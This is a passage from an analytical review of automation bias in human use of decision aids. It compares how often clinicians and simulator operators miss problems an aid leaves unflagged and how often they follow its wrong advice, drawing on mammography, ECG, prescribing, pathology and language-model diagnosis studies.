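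Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (brief stops of the gaze) a second instead of 0.47. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain the loss of almost half of the correct decisions, unless the skipped fixations were the ones needed to find the cancers. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved on average. This kind of search is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but it leaves less time to find a cancer anywhere else.

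Taib and colleagues suggest that, because readers can dismiss false prompts, manufacturers should give priority to reducing misses, but without increasing the number of prompts. For a given system these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold catches more cancers by marking more areas. More prompts also slowed the readers, from a median of 25 seconds on cases with none to 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Hall (2026) reports other limits of the study in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. It tested only one manufacturer's AI, and the readers had little experience with such systems.

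A French study found less difference between the two errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. They left 32 of 52 missed cancers (62%) and 201 of 394 false alarms (51%) uncorrected, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These totals combine the AI's errors with those of human first readers, and the second readers never examined the cases without a first reading, so there is no unaided baseline. The odds that second readers would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI, and most of that difference came from the AI's false alarms.

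### Why false prompts may mislead readers less

One likely reason is how often the prompts appear. A reader who sees about two on every woman's films, almost all of them false, soon learns that a prompt by itself means little. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine, by contrast, were responding to a rare warning from a system that was usually right.

False prompts are also easy to check, because a prompt marks a place on the film that the reader can look at again within seconds. In the AutoCAMS experiments, by contrast, checking a diagnosis meant opening several displays one after another. Checking for a missing prompt on a mammogram is much harder than checking a false one, because the reader has to search all the images for something that may not be there.

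These studies have not properly tested either explanation. Doing so would require changing how often false prompts appear, or how hard they are to check, while keeping the films the same. Alberdi and colleagues did not set out to study false prompts in 2004, and they tried to keep them about as frequent as in the earlier trial.

Sossavi and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence on how well readers check the AI's prompts. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications, 46% of those on tiny benign calcifications and only 21% of those on benign masses. Large calcifications are usually easy to recognise as harmless, while a benign mass can look much like a cancer, so a second look seems to help most when the image makes clear whether the finding is harmless. But the readers might have recalled the same women for those masses without AI, so we can't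 tell how many of these errors the false alarms caused.

A reader who looks again also needs the skill to interpret what is there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without false marks, but only 23% when the AI marked a harmless feature. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Experience may protect readers less when the AI suggests a classification for the whole mammogram. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions of this kind misled even very experienced radiologists.

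## Diagnosis and treatment choice with a suggested answer

Many medical aids suggest an answer for every case, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a category for a whole mammogram. This leaves few opportunities for omission errors. Researchers count how many doctors follow wrong suggestions and report a commission rate.

Omission errors would also be hard to detect in the most common experiment, because doctors answer each case before they see the aid's suggestion and so have already finished looking for problems. Researchers can tell when a doctor gives up a right answer, but not whether she would have stopped looking too soon if she had seen the suggestion from the start.

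### Changes from right to wrong

A *negative consultation* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed it as a measure of automation bias in their review of healthcare studies. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, defines a commission error similarly, as wrong advice displacing a correct independent judgement. Skitka's definition of a commission error also covers a doctor who followed the aid after having no view of her own or a different wrong one.

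An experiment with general practitioners shows how much the result depends on the denominator. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012; published with Roudsari and Wyatt in 2014) asked 26 British doctors to choose treatments for 20 written cases each, before and after seeing advice from a simulated decision aid. The advice was right in 364 of the 520 cases and wrong in 156. The doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one 27 times.

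| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 27/520 | 5.2% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 27/156 | 17.3% |
| Cases with wrong advice and a right first answer | 27/79 | 34% |

The last row is an estimate that assumes doctors were right at first in half of the wrong-advice cases, as they were in the experiment as a whole. It is the only row that corresponds to the share of correct decisions lost, though it is not a net figure.

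The 5.2% rate depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong. If 10% of the advice had been wrong instead of 30%, the same doctors behaving the same way would have had a rate of about 1.7%.

Goddard describes the 17.3% as the share of wrong advice that doctors followed, but the figure leaves out cases where doctors switched from one wrong answer to the aid's wrong answer. Doctors changed their answers 117 times, and in 22 of these changes the old and new answers were both right or both wrong. If all 22 were switches to the aid's wrong answer, doctors followed 31% of the wrong advice.

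*Confidence in AI in general practice* cites research on skin cancer in which only 10% of general practitioners correctly disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis. This doesn't conflict with Goddard's 5.2% rate of negative consultations, because the other 90% include doctors who would have made the same mistake without AI, and Goddard's rate excludes such cases.

Westbrook and colleagues (2005) and McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) studied clinicians who looked up answers in electronic sources. After searching, the clinicians changed 7% and 11% of their answers, respectively, from right to wrong. These rates are similar to Goddard's 5.2%, but a search doesn't produce a single suggested answer that researchers can mark as right or wrong. Clinicians may also have misread accurate pages, so wrong advice may not have caused all of these errors.

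Goddard concluded that the doctors in her study could not tell good advice from bad, and the counts support her. The doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one 68 times. If their first answers were equally accurate whether the aid was right or wrong, they accepted about 38% of the advice that could correct a mistake and about 34% of the advice that could cause one. Their first answers were wrong so often that the aid would still have improved accuracy unless about half or more of its advice had been wrong.

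Doctors with more years in practice changed their answers less often (a correlation of −0.61), but they were not significantly more accurate before or after the advice. Their reluctance to change would have led them to reject some good advice as well as some bad. Four doctors described the aid as unreliable, yet all four changed some answers after seeing its advice, and two changed at least one from right to wrong.

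Goddard's scoring may have raised the error count slightly. If a doctor named a suitable drug without a dose and then adopted the aid's wrong dose, Goddard scored the first answer as right and the change as an error. Most of the wrong advice named an unsuitable drug or dose, so following it was a commission error in the ordinary sense.

### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a suggested diagnosis with the trace. Researchers have studied what happens when the machine wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. Doctors often treat atrial fibrillation with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause serious bleeding.

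In an older study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports a higher rate, 40%, in Swedish primary care. The software diagnosed one of these two rhythms in 988 patients and was wrong in 89. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need.

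The 40% is the share of wrong advice that the doctors accepted. It isn't a rate of negative consultations, because nobody recorded what the doctors would have concluded without the printed diagnosis, and some would have misread the trace anyway. Dividing the number of accepted wrong diagnoses by all 988 patients gives 3.6%, which makes the same behaviour look like a minor problem.

The Swedish researchers started from traces on which the software had reported an abnormal rhythm, so their study could not include patients whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed. A doctor who accepts a reading of "normal" for such a patient makes an omission error, and the study could not count these errors. Automatic ECG readings commonly leave out findings. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic and expert readings for 526 patients. Among the misread traces, 58%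 had a finding that the software left out and 57% had one that it wrongly added, so some had both.

Routine records include every kind of reading but don't show which ones were wrong. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated ECG readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. Without a separate check of the traces, we can't tell whether the group with 16 to 23 years caught more mistakes or changed more readings that were right.

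### Categories that are too low or too high

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to a suggested category for a mammogram. The categories came from BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal, through benign and probably benign, to highly suggestive of cancer. In the experiment, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

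| Readers | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The gaps are measured against readers who had correct suggestions, so they are not excess rates. They still set an upper limit on the harm of wrong advice if correct suggestions did not make readers less accurate and the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult. Under those conditions, wrong suggestions led inexperienced readers to miss at most 75% of the decisions they would otherwise have got right, and very experienced readers at most 45%.

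Sánchez cautions that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening. But rarer errors could make the effect larger, since a radiologist who seldom sees the AI fail has less reason to doubt it.

A wrong category can be too high or too low, and the harms differ. A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion of "suspicious" sends a healthy woman for an unnecessary biopsy, while one who follows a wrong suggestion of "benign" misses a cancer. Suppose six of the 12 wrong suggestions were too high and six too low. A radiologist who followed all six high ones and four low ones would have the same error rate, 83%, as one who followed four high ones and all six low ones, but the second would have made two more errors that could miss a cancer.

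Calling both errors "commission" hides missed disease. A radiologist who takes no action because the aid wrongly suggested "benign" has relied on an all-clear, so she makes an omission error. Only the unnecessary biopsy is a commission error. Readers can apply this distinction if a study reports results separately for suggested categories that were too high and too low, but not if it reports only a single accuracy figure.

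The same difficulty arises with only two possible answers. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025) asked ophthalmologists whether inflammation of the cornea came from an infection or an immune reaction. The answer affects whether to prescribe steroid drops, which can worsen an infection. The doctors judged each case from images alone and then saw an AI classification that the researchers had made wrong in 30% of cases.

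Unlike Dratsch's comparison, this experiment included an unaided baseline. According to Ophthalmology360, a trade publication, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of doctors who did not specialise in the cornea from 54.5% to 31.6%. That is an excess rate of 23 points and a loss of 42% of their correct decisions. Corneal specialists' accuracy fell from 60.3% to 53.2%, a relative loss of 12% that could be due to chance.

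Accuracy across all cases was 75.2% before the AI's suggestions and 75.9% after them. The help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones almost cancelled out, so it would seem from the overall figures alone that the AI made no difference.

A doctor who wrongly accepts the AI's suggestion of "immune reaction" leaves an infection untreated. This is still a commission error, because the AI named a different illness that needs its own treatment. The overall error rate combines these missed infections with cases in which a doctor wrongly accepted "infection" and withheld useful steroids.

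### Tumour estimates under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied numerical estimates rather than choices between categories. Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated this percentage for 20 images. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI estimate shown. In each session, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

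The researchers scored an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the participant moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake. The other 38, or 7% of all assessments with AI, were negative consultations, in which a right estimate became wrong.

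On average, the participants' estimates were closer to the true percentage with AI than without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI improved performance. But the 67 changes produced nine more wrong classifications than right ones. An AI can bring most estimates closer to the truth and still move some that are near the threshold to the wrong side. For a laboratory deciding whether to run a test, which side of the threshold an estimate falls on may matter more than the average error.

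The researchers take the fact that 7% lies within the earlier review's range of 6% to 11% as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across medical settings. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the denominator of the 7% includes every assessment in which the AI was right. Each image could produce at most 28 negative consultations, so the AI must have been on the wrong side of the threshold for at least two images. Participants would have changed from right to wrong in 68% of the assessments with wrong advice if there were exactly two such images, and in 14% if there were ten.

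Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and the same person could easily estimate 23% one day and 28% two weeks later. A group that made both sets of estimates without the AI would have shown how often such changes happen.

Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 in each condition, but with so few events the experiment could have missed a difference of about four percentage points. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

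Their evidence that people relied more on the AI when hurried is stronger, because it uses nearly all the assessments. They measured how far each participant moved from the original estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means no movement and 1 means full agreement. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced participants moved less.

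The AI gave an estimate for every sample, and following a wrong one was a commission error. Its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. High estimates are more dangerous here because they can lead a laboratory to test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment. A low estimate can lead it to reject a usable sample. With mammograms, a category that is too low risks missing disease, so we learn little from the direction of an error unless we know what the doctor will do with the answer.

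### Advice from language models

Large language models can discuss a whole case and suggest several diagnoses with reasons. Doctors who use them may ignore good suggestions as well as follow bad ones. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to it evidently missed a lot of good advice, either because they rejected it or because they never asked the right question.

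A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, directly tested whether physicians who had learned about AI would still follow its mistakes when they could choose whether to consult it. Sánchez reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course. One group received ordinary suggestions from a language model for six written cases. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately than the group given ordinary suggestions.

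Wrong suggestions still lowered the accuracy of physicians who had taken the course. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without a model, so the loss of accuracy doesn't measure how many more errors physicians made than they would have made without one. Because physicians could leave the model's suggestions unread, the difference between the groups probably understates how much a wrong suggestion affects someone who reads it.

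*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's list of possible diagnoses, and that biased answers greatly reduced this gain. The smaller gain does not show harm, because physicians given biased answers may still have been more accurate than they would have been alone.

The effect of wrong advice may have little to do with automation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or what they believed was a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If doctors defer to any confident second opinion, teaching them about AI's weaknesses would address only part of the problem.

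A before-and-after study can show overall improvement even if many individual consultations made the answer worse. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested AMIE, a conversational medical AI from Google. Nine ophthalmologists worked on 100 written cases, with three assessing each case. Each listed three possible diagnoses in order, read AMIE's answer and then could revise the list. They revised it in 32% of the 300 assessments.

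| Ophthalmologists | Right diagnosis first, before AMIE | Right diagnosis first, after AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |

Each grade made 100 assessments, so each percentage is also a count. Right first choices rose from 251 to 262 overall, but the residents' total fell, so at least one resident must have replaced a right first choice with a wrong one. All 38 first choices that were wrong at the end could have been right at the beginning. The rate of negative consultations could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 13% of assessments.

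AMIE's first choice was wrong in 17 of the 100 cases, so doctors received wrong advice in 51 assessments. The researchers would need to report changes for those 51 assessments separately to show how the doctors handled wrong advice, as Goddard did with her four combinations of right and wrong.

Answering before they saw the suggestion may also have made these ophthalmologists harder to sway. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. For physicians, the effect was especially strong when a language model's explanation came first. A doctor who opens a case with a suggested diagnosis already on the screen also sees the recommendation first.

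AMIE's advice was also incomplete in eight of the 100 cases, where its first three diagnoses did not include the right one. An ophthalmologist who had listed the right diagnosis and removed it after reading AMIE's answer would have made a commission error, because she followed wrong advice over her own judgment. One who never thought of it, and stopped looking because AMIE's list seemed complete, would have made an omission error. The study could detect only the removal, because every doctor had to list her own diagnoses before seeing AMIE's.

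Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, scored two language models' answers to ophthalmology questions for accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores measure how often an answer gives doctors an opportunity to make an omission error, but not how often they would make one. To measure the error rate, researchers could give one group of doctors an incomplete list of possible diagnoses at the start of a case and another group no list, then compare how often each group misses the diagnosis left off the list.

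## Why the balance differs between tasks

Mammogram readers' performance suffers more when the aid fails to give a prompt than when it gives a false one, while students in the flight simulator followed wrong directives more often than they overlooked unannounced events. Task structure, workload and the effort of checking the aid could explain such differences. Experimenters have varied workload directly, as well as how much work it takes to reject a suggestion. The evidence for task structure comes mostly from comparing studies that also differ in their participants, equipment and stakes.

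### When is a check worth making?

Suppose a person can either accept an aid's output or check it. The aid's silence counts as output too, since a person can accept it or look for a problem anyway. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output and *C* the cost of a check in time and effort. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth making when

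*p* × *L* > *C*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose an aid monitors 10,000 cases, of which 1% have a problem. It catches 94% of the problems and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases.

| Output | Problem | No problem | Total | Chance that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 94 | 99 | 193 | 51% |
| Silence | 6 | 9,801 | 9,807 | 0.06% |

If accepting a wrong output is 100 times as bad as having to make a check, checking is worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability that the output is wrong, is above 1%. A person who follows this rule checks all 193 alerts, rejects the 99 false ones and never checks when the aid gives no alert. Her commission rate is zero and her omission rate is 100%, unless she happens to notice a problem without looking for it. Finding the six missed problems would take 9,807 checks, about 1,630 per problem. That would be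 worthwhile only if missing a problem were more than 1,630 times as bad as having to make a check.

The harm from an error and the effort of checking probably differ between what an aid flags and what it leaves unflagged. In cancer screening, missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman, which is a reason to check what the aid left unflagged, but doing so takes longer than checking a flag.

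The rarity of problems matters more in this example than the quality of the aid. Even an aid that caught only 70% of the problems would be wrong in 0.3% of the cases it didn't flag. But if half of all cases had a problem, the original aid would be wrong in about 6% of the cases it didn't flag and only 1% of those it did. Many experiments are closer to this than to ordinary work. In the 2004 mammography study, for instance, half of the women had cancer. If people adjust their checking to how often they expect problems, such studies could understate how often people at work overlook problems that the aid misses.

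### Silence and alerts

The model predicts that people will check alerts more than silences, and the prescribing students did. In the six scenarios with alerts switched on, each student had 28 medicines to order. Six of these medicines triggered an alert, and half of those alerts were false. Three of the other 22 were dangerous, so silence was wrong 14% of the time. Students opened the relevant drug page for about half of the false alerts but for only 15% of the dangerous medicines without an alert. Breast screening also fits the model, since readers usually rechecked falsely prompted areas and dismissed them.

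The flight simulator results do not fit this explanation. About 6% of the aid's directives were wrong. Unannounced events were in progress for roughly 60 of the 4,000 seconds of flying, assuming students had as long to respond to waypoints as to gauges. Students who glanced at the instruments when there was no message would therefore have found a missed event at most about 2% of the time. They had more reason to check the instruments when the aid gave a directive than when it was silent, yet they followed 65% of the wrong directives and missed only 41% of the unannounced events.

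The layout of the task may explain the low omission rate. The gauges and the map were always on the screen, so a student could notice an indicator in its red zone without deciding to check the aid. By contrast, a dangerous dose looks like any other until the doctor compares it with the patient's history or a reference. People may make fewer omission errors when they can see a problem without looking for it.

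The commission rate may be high because the alerts called for an immediate action. A person who is directed to press a particular button, or who sees a fire warning with a well-practised response, can act without looking at anything else, even though the alert also shows where to look. A prompt on a mammogram marks a place, but the reader still has to decide what to do.

Two experiments varied how far an aid directs the user's actions, and only Sarter and Schroeder's experiment on icing found that this mattered. The contrast between cockpits and mammograms therefore still comes mainly from comparing different studies.

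### An experiment with equal odds

The experiment by Dixon and colleagues can't show which error is more common in ordinary use, because each group of students knew which fault its aid had. But it is a good test of whether people neglect an aid's silence even when silence is as likely to be wrong as an alert.

The students kept a moving target in place with a joystick while they watched a gauge. To read the gauge, they had to combine the positions of a bar and a needle into one number in their heads, then work out whether it was inside a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. Each student completed 80 trials, and the gauge failed in half of them. One aid missed 32 of the 40 failures, so 32 of its 72 silences (44%) were wrong. The other raised 32 false alarms in addition to 40 correct ones, so 32 of its 72 alerts (44%) were wrong.

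If the losses and costs were also equal, the model would predict equal amounts of checking. Yet students left unreported only 5% of the failures that the first aid missed, but they reported a failure after 35% of the second aid's false alarms.

Students without an aid provide an approximate baseline. Their ability to tell failures from normal readings implies that they would miss about 6% or 7% of failures and wrongly report about the same share of normal readings, if they were equally prone to both errors. The missing alerts therefore seem to have added no omission errors, while the false alarms added nearly 30 percentage points to the rate of wrong reports.

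Students with the miss-prone aid caught almost every failure it missed, partly because they were more willing to report failures in general. When the aid gave no alert and nothing was wrong, they reported a failure in 18% of trials, compared with 7% for students with a perfect aid.

People can evidently monitor a silent aid well. In this experiment, participants knew that the aid missed failures, and each failure stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds. The screen also flashed red after every wrong answer, feedback that the prescribing students did not have.

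The comparison still favoured the group with missing alerts. A student who misread the gauge when an alert was missing could look again a few seconds later, but one who responded to a false alarm could not undo the response. Each group also had only seven or eight students, so 5% and 35% are rough figures.

### Do misses and false alarms affect different behaviour?

According to Meyer's analysis of warnings, people using a faulty aid should base their compliance with alerts only on how often the alerts are right, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. If they did, experience with false alarms would reduce only commission errors, and experience with misses would reduce only omission errors. The AutoCAMS training experiments came close to this pattern, because students became wary only of the function that had failed.

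Dixon and colleagues tested the rule by measuring attention as well as errors. They recorded how far students let the target drift before anything had happened in a trial. A student who relied fully on the aid could ignore the gauge then and concentrate on the joystick. They also timed students' responses to correct alerts, since a student who fully trusted an alert had no reason to check the gauge first.

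| Aid | Average tracking error before any event | Response time to a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 98 | 0.41 seconds |
| Missed failures | 182 | 0.37 seconds |
| Raised false alarms | 243 | 1.69 seconds |

(The text of the paper gives 98 as the unaided students' tracking error and 131 as the error with the perfect aid. It also describes the aid as an improvement, so the two figures are probably the wrong way round, and the table assumes this.)

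Misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked the target less well because they were watching the gauge, but they responded to its alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid. False alarms affected both behaviours. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took four times as long to respond to a correct alert, and they also tracked badly when the aid was silent. They had no need to watch the gauge then, because this aid never missed a failure and they knew its errors were false alarms.

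Earlier experiments with simulated drones gave similar results, but with weaker statistical evidence. One of them, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' eyes. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that study drew pilots' attention from their other tasks to the instruments the aid was monitoring. In another experiment, with aids whose reliability ranged from 55% to 100%, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance, but each also slightly reduced the other behaviour. Compliance and reliance therefore seem to be partly separate, though the evidence that misses reduce compliance is mixed.

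Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms have a wider effect because people notice them and may conclude that the aid is bad in general. A false alarm is obvious as soon as the person checks the gauge, but a miss may go unnoticed for a long time. Alternatively, the alarms themselves may have distracted students from the joystick, since the false-alarm group heard far more of them than the other groups.

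An aid with many false alarms does not necessarily reduce both human errors, even though people seem to comply with it less and rely on it less. Students with such an aid detected failures less accurately than those with no aid. The experiment could not test whether their extra watching prevented omission errors, because that aid never missed a failure. Mammogram readers in the 2004 study were used to frequent false prompts, but they still found fewer unmarked cancers than readers without prompts.

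### More work, more omissions?

Workload could affect omission errors more than commission errors. A person with several tasks can stop watching a silent aid without immediate consequence, but an alert interrupts her whatever she is doing.

The classic evidence comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), whose participants supervised an automated system that monitored engine readings. Some also had to track a target and manage fuel. With all three tasks, participants became poor at noticing the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they were very good at noticing failures. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

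A more reliable aid might have a similar effect. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) as evidence that highly reliable automation makes automation bias more common. The checking model would predict this. In the invented example, raising the share of problems caught from 94% to 99% would cut the chance that a silence is wrong from 0.06% to 0.01%, so people would have even less reason to look. The aid would miss one problem instead of six, but people would be less likely to catch it.

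Both of these experiments concern omission errors, and the effect of workload on commission errors is less clear. Interruptions did not significantly affect either type of error in prescribing. A ten-second limit moved pathologists' estimates slightly closer to the AI's. In the flight simulator, the students who found the task easy made more commission errors.

In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in studies with a single task, usually one that involved making a diagnosis instead of monitoring a system. They use this finding to challenge the idea that people over-rely on aids only when they have several things to do. They suggest that the total mental load matters, whether it comes from several tasks or from one difficult one.

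Their own later experiment gives this idea little support. The prescribing students who made omission errors reported a lower mental load than those who caught the dangerous medicine. Checking may itself have made the work more demanding. If so, comparing the two groups' reported load couldn't show whether a heavy load causes errors. To test that, researchers need to impose the load themselves, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did.

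### Tired operators checked more

Lack of sleep makes any task take more effort, so the model predicts that tired people will check less. Another AutoCAMS experiment found the opposite. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. AFIRA diagnosed all 36 faults in its six blocks correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis towards the end of the second session. Half the students encountered this failure during the day and half at night.

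Seven of the 16 students in the day group (44%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 in the night group (6%). A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 27. Students also checked more carefully throughout the night sessions. They opened 97% of the readings they needed to test each diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

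Students took this extra care at night, but they also rated the work as more effortful and responded more slowly to the connection symbol, one of their side tasks. They seem to have put the diagnosis ahead of less important work, perhaps because they knew they were likely to make mistakes. The researchers add that checking may also have helped students stay awake, and that tired people might not check more if they already had a heavy workload.

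Fatigue and workload are different, so this experiment doesn't contradict the one on multiple tasks. It also measured only commission errors, because the general alarm worked for every fault. A tired operator might check every diagnosis carefully and still overlook a fault that triggered no alarm.

### The cost of checking and the cost of disagreeing

Lyell and Coiera use the term *verification complexity* for how demanding it is to check an aid's output. Glancing at one gauge is a simple check. Checking whether a drug suits a patient is more complex because the doctor has to combine facts about both. The single-task studies in which they found automation bias typically involved complex checks.

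This finding comes from comparing different studies, and Lyell and Coiera describe the literature as fragmented, with large differences in how researchers report the bias. Few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control condition. Tasks that are hard to check may also be hard to do, in which case people would make many errors even without an aid. The finding therefore doesn't show how much of the error rate comes from the difficulty of checking. When the prescribing researchers made their scenarios more complex, neither error rate changed significantly with incorrect alerts.

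The burden of disagreeing with an aid is easier to vary. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 Americans through an online research platform. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and was asked whether the figure above each table, supposedly from an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

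Half of the participants could reject a figure with a single click. The others also had to type in the correct value, which led them to reject fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong figures, which is a commission error, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. These changes roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it. After the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task, the difference was not significant.

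So the extra work made people more willing to accept whatever the AI suggested, without making them noticeably worse at the task overall. The requirement would seem harmful to anyone who looked only at the wrong suggestions. In the prescribing experiment, disagreeing with an alert also took more work than obeying it, which may have raised the commission rate. Writing about clinical software, Greengrass cites a report that automation bias is particularly pronounced where an interface encourages people to accept advice by default.

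Beck and colleagues had no group without AI suggestions, so their results show the effect of the extra work but not the excess commission rate. Omission errors were also impossible because the AI suggested a figure for every table.

The kind of mistake mattered far more than the typing. Participants rejected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. If each of the four kinds of mistake appeared once among the scored tables, participants accepted about a third of the wrong figures overall. The table was in front of them in every case, so looking at it took the same effort. They accepted most of the rule-breaking figures because they could look at the table without understanding what was wrong. This comparison is weaker than the one on typing, because each kind of mistake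 came with different tables.

### Errors when checking was cheap

The model is weakest at explaining why people check wrong advice and still follow it. In the prescribing experiment, the drug reference was part of the program and Lyell and colleagues set no time limit. A typical short scenario took under three minutes. Yet many students followed a false alert even after opening the page that contradicted it, much as people did with wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS.

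We can allow for this by adding a term *d*, the share of the aid's errors that a check reveals. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. In the prescribing experiment, 83% of students followed a false alert if they did not open the page, and 46% did if they opened it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, opening the page prevented about 45% of the errors. Since half of the alerts were false, checking one was worthwhile if *L* was more than about four times *C*. For a medicine without an alert, *L* had to be more than about 16 times *C*.

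With a real patient, the harm from a dangerous medicine would easily outweigh a minute of reading, so doctors who knew these failure rates should check everything. The students did not know the rates, and their patients were invented. Even so, a low value of *d* shows that many checks failed but can't explain why. The model describes when people should check, but a large part of the commission rate depends on how they interpret what they see.

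In diagnosis, *d* may be close to zero. The general practitioners in Goddard's study accepted bad advice almost as readily as good advice, although they had already answered each case themselves. Spending more time on the same information might not have reduced their errors. This could be one reason commission errors remain common in diagnosis even when the doctor has all the evidence.

The model also assumes people have a reasonable idea of *p*. Greengrass describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where it led them from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. If wrong answers feel as convincing as right ones, doctors can't use their confidence to decide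 which cases to check.

In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of a dashboard. Those who had learned that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. In terms of the model, people responded to information about *p* but not to a reminder of *L*. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this was only a correlation. The study did not separate omission from commission errors.

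A financial incentive had similarly little effect. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and accuracy did not improve. This was a weak test, because the offer was worth about 7.5 pence to an average participant, on top of a payment of £1.95.

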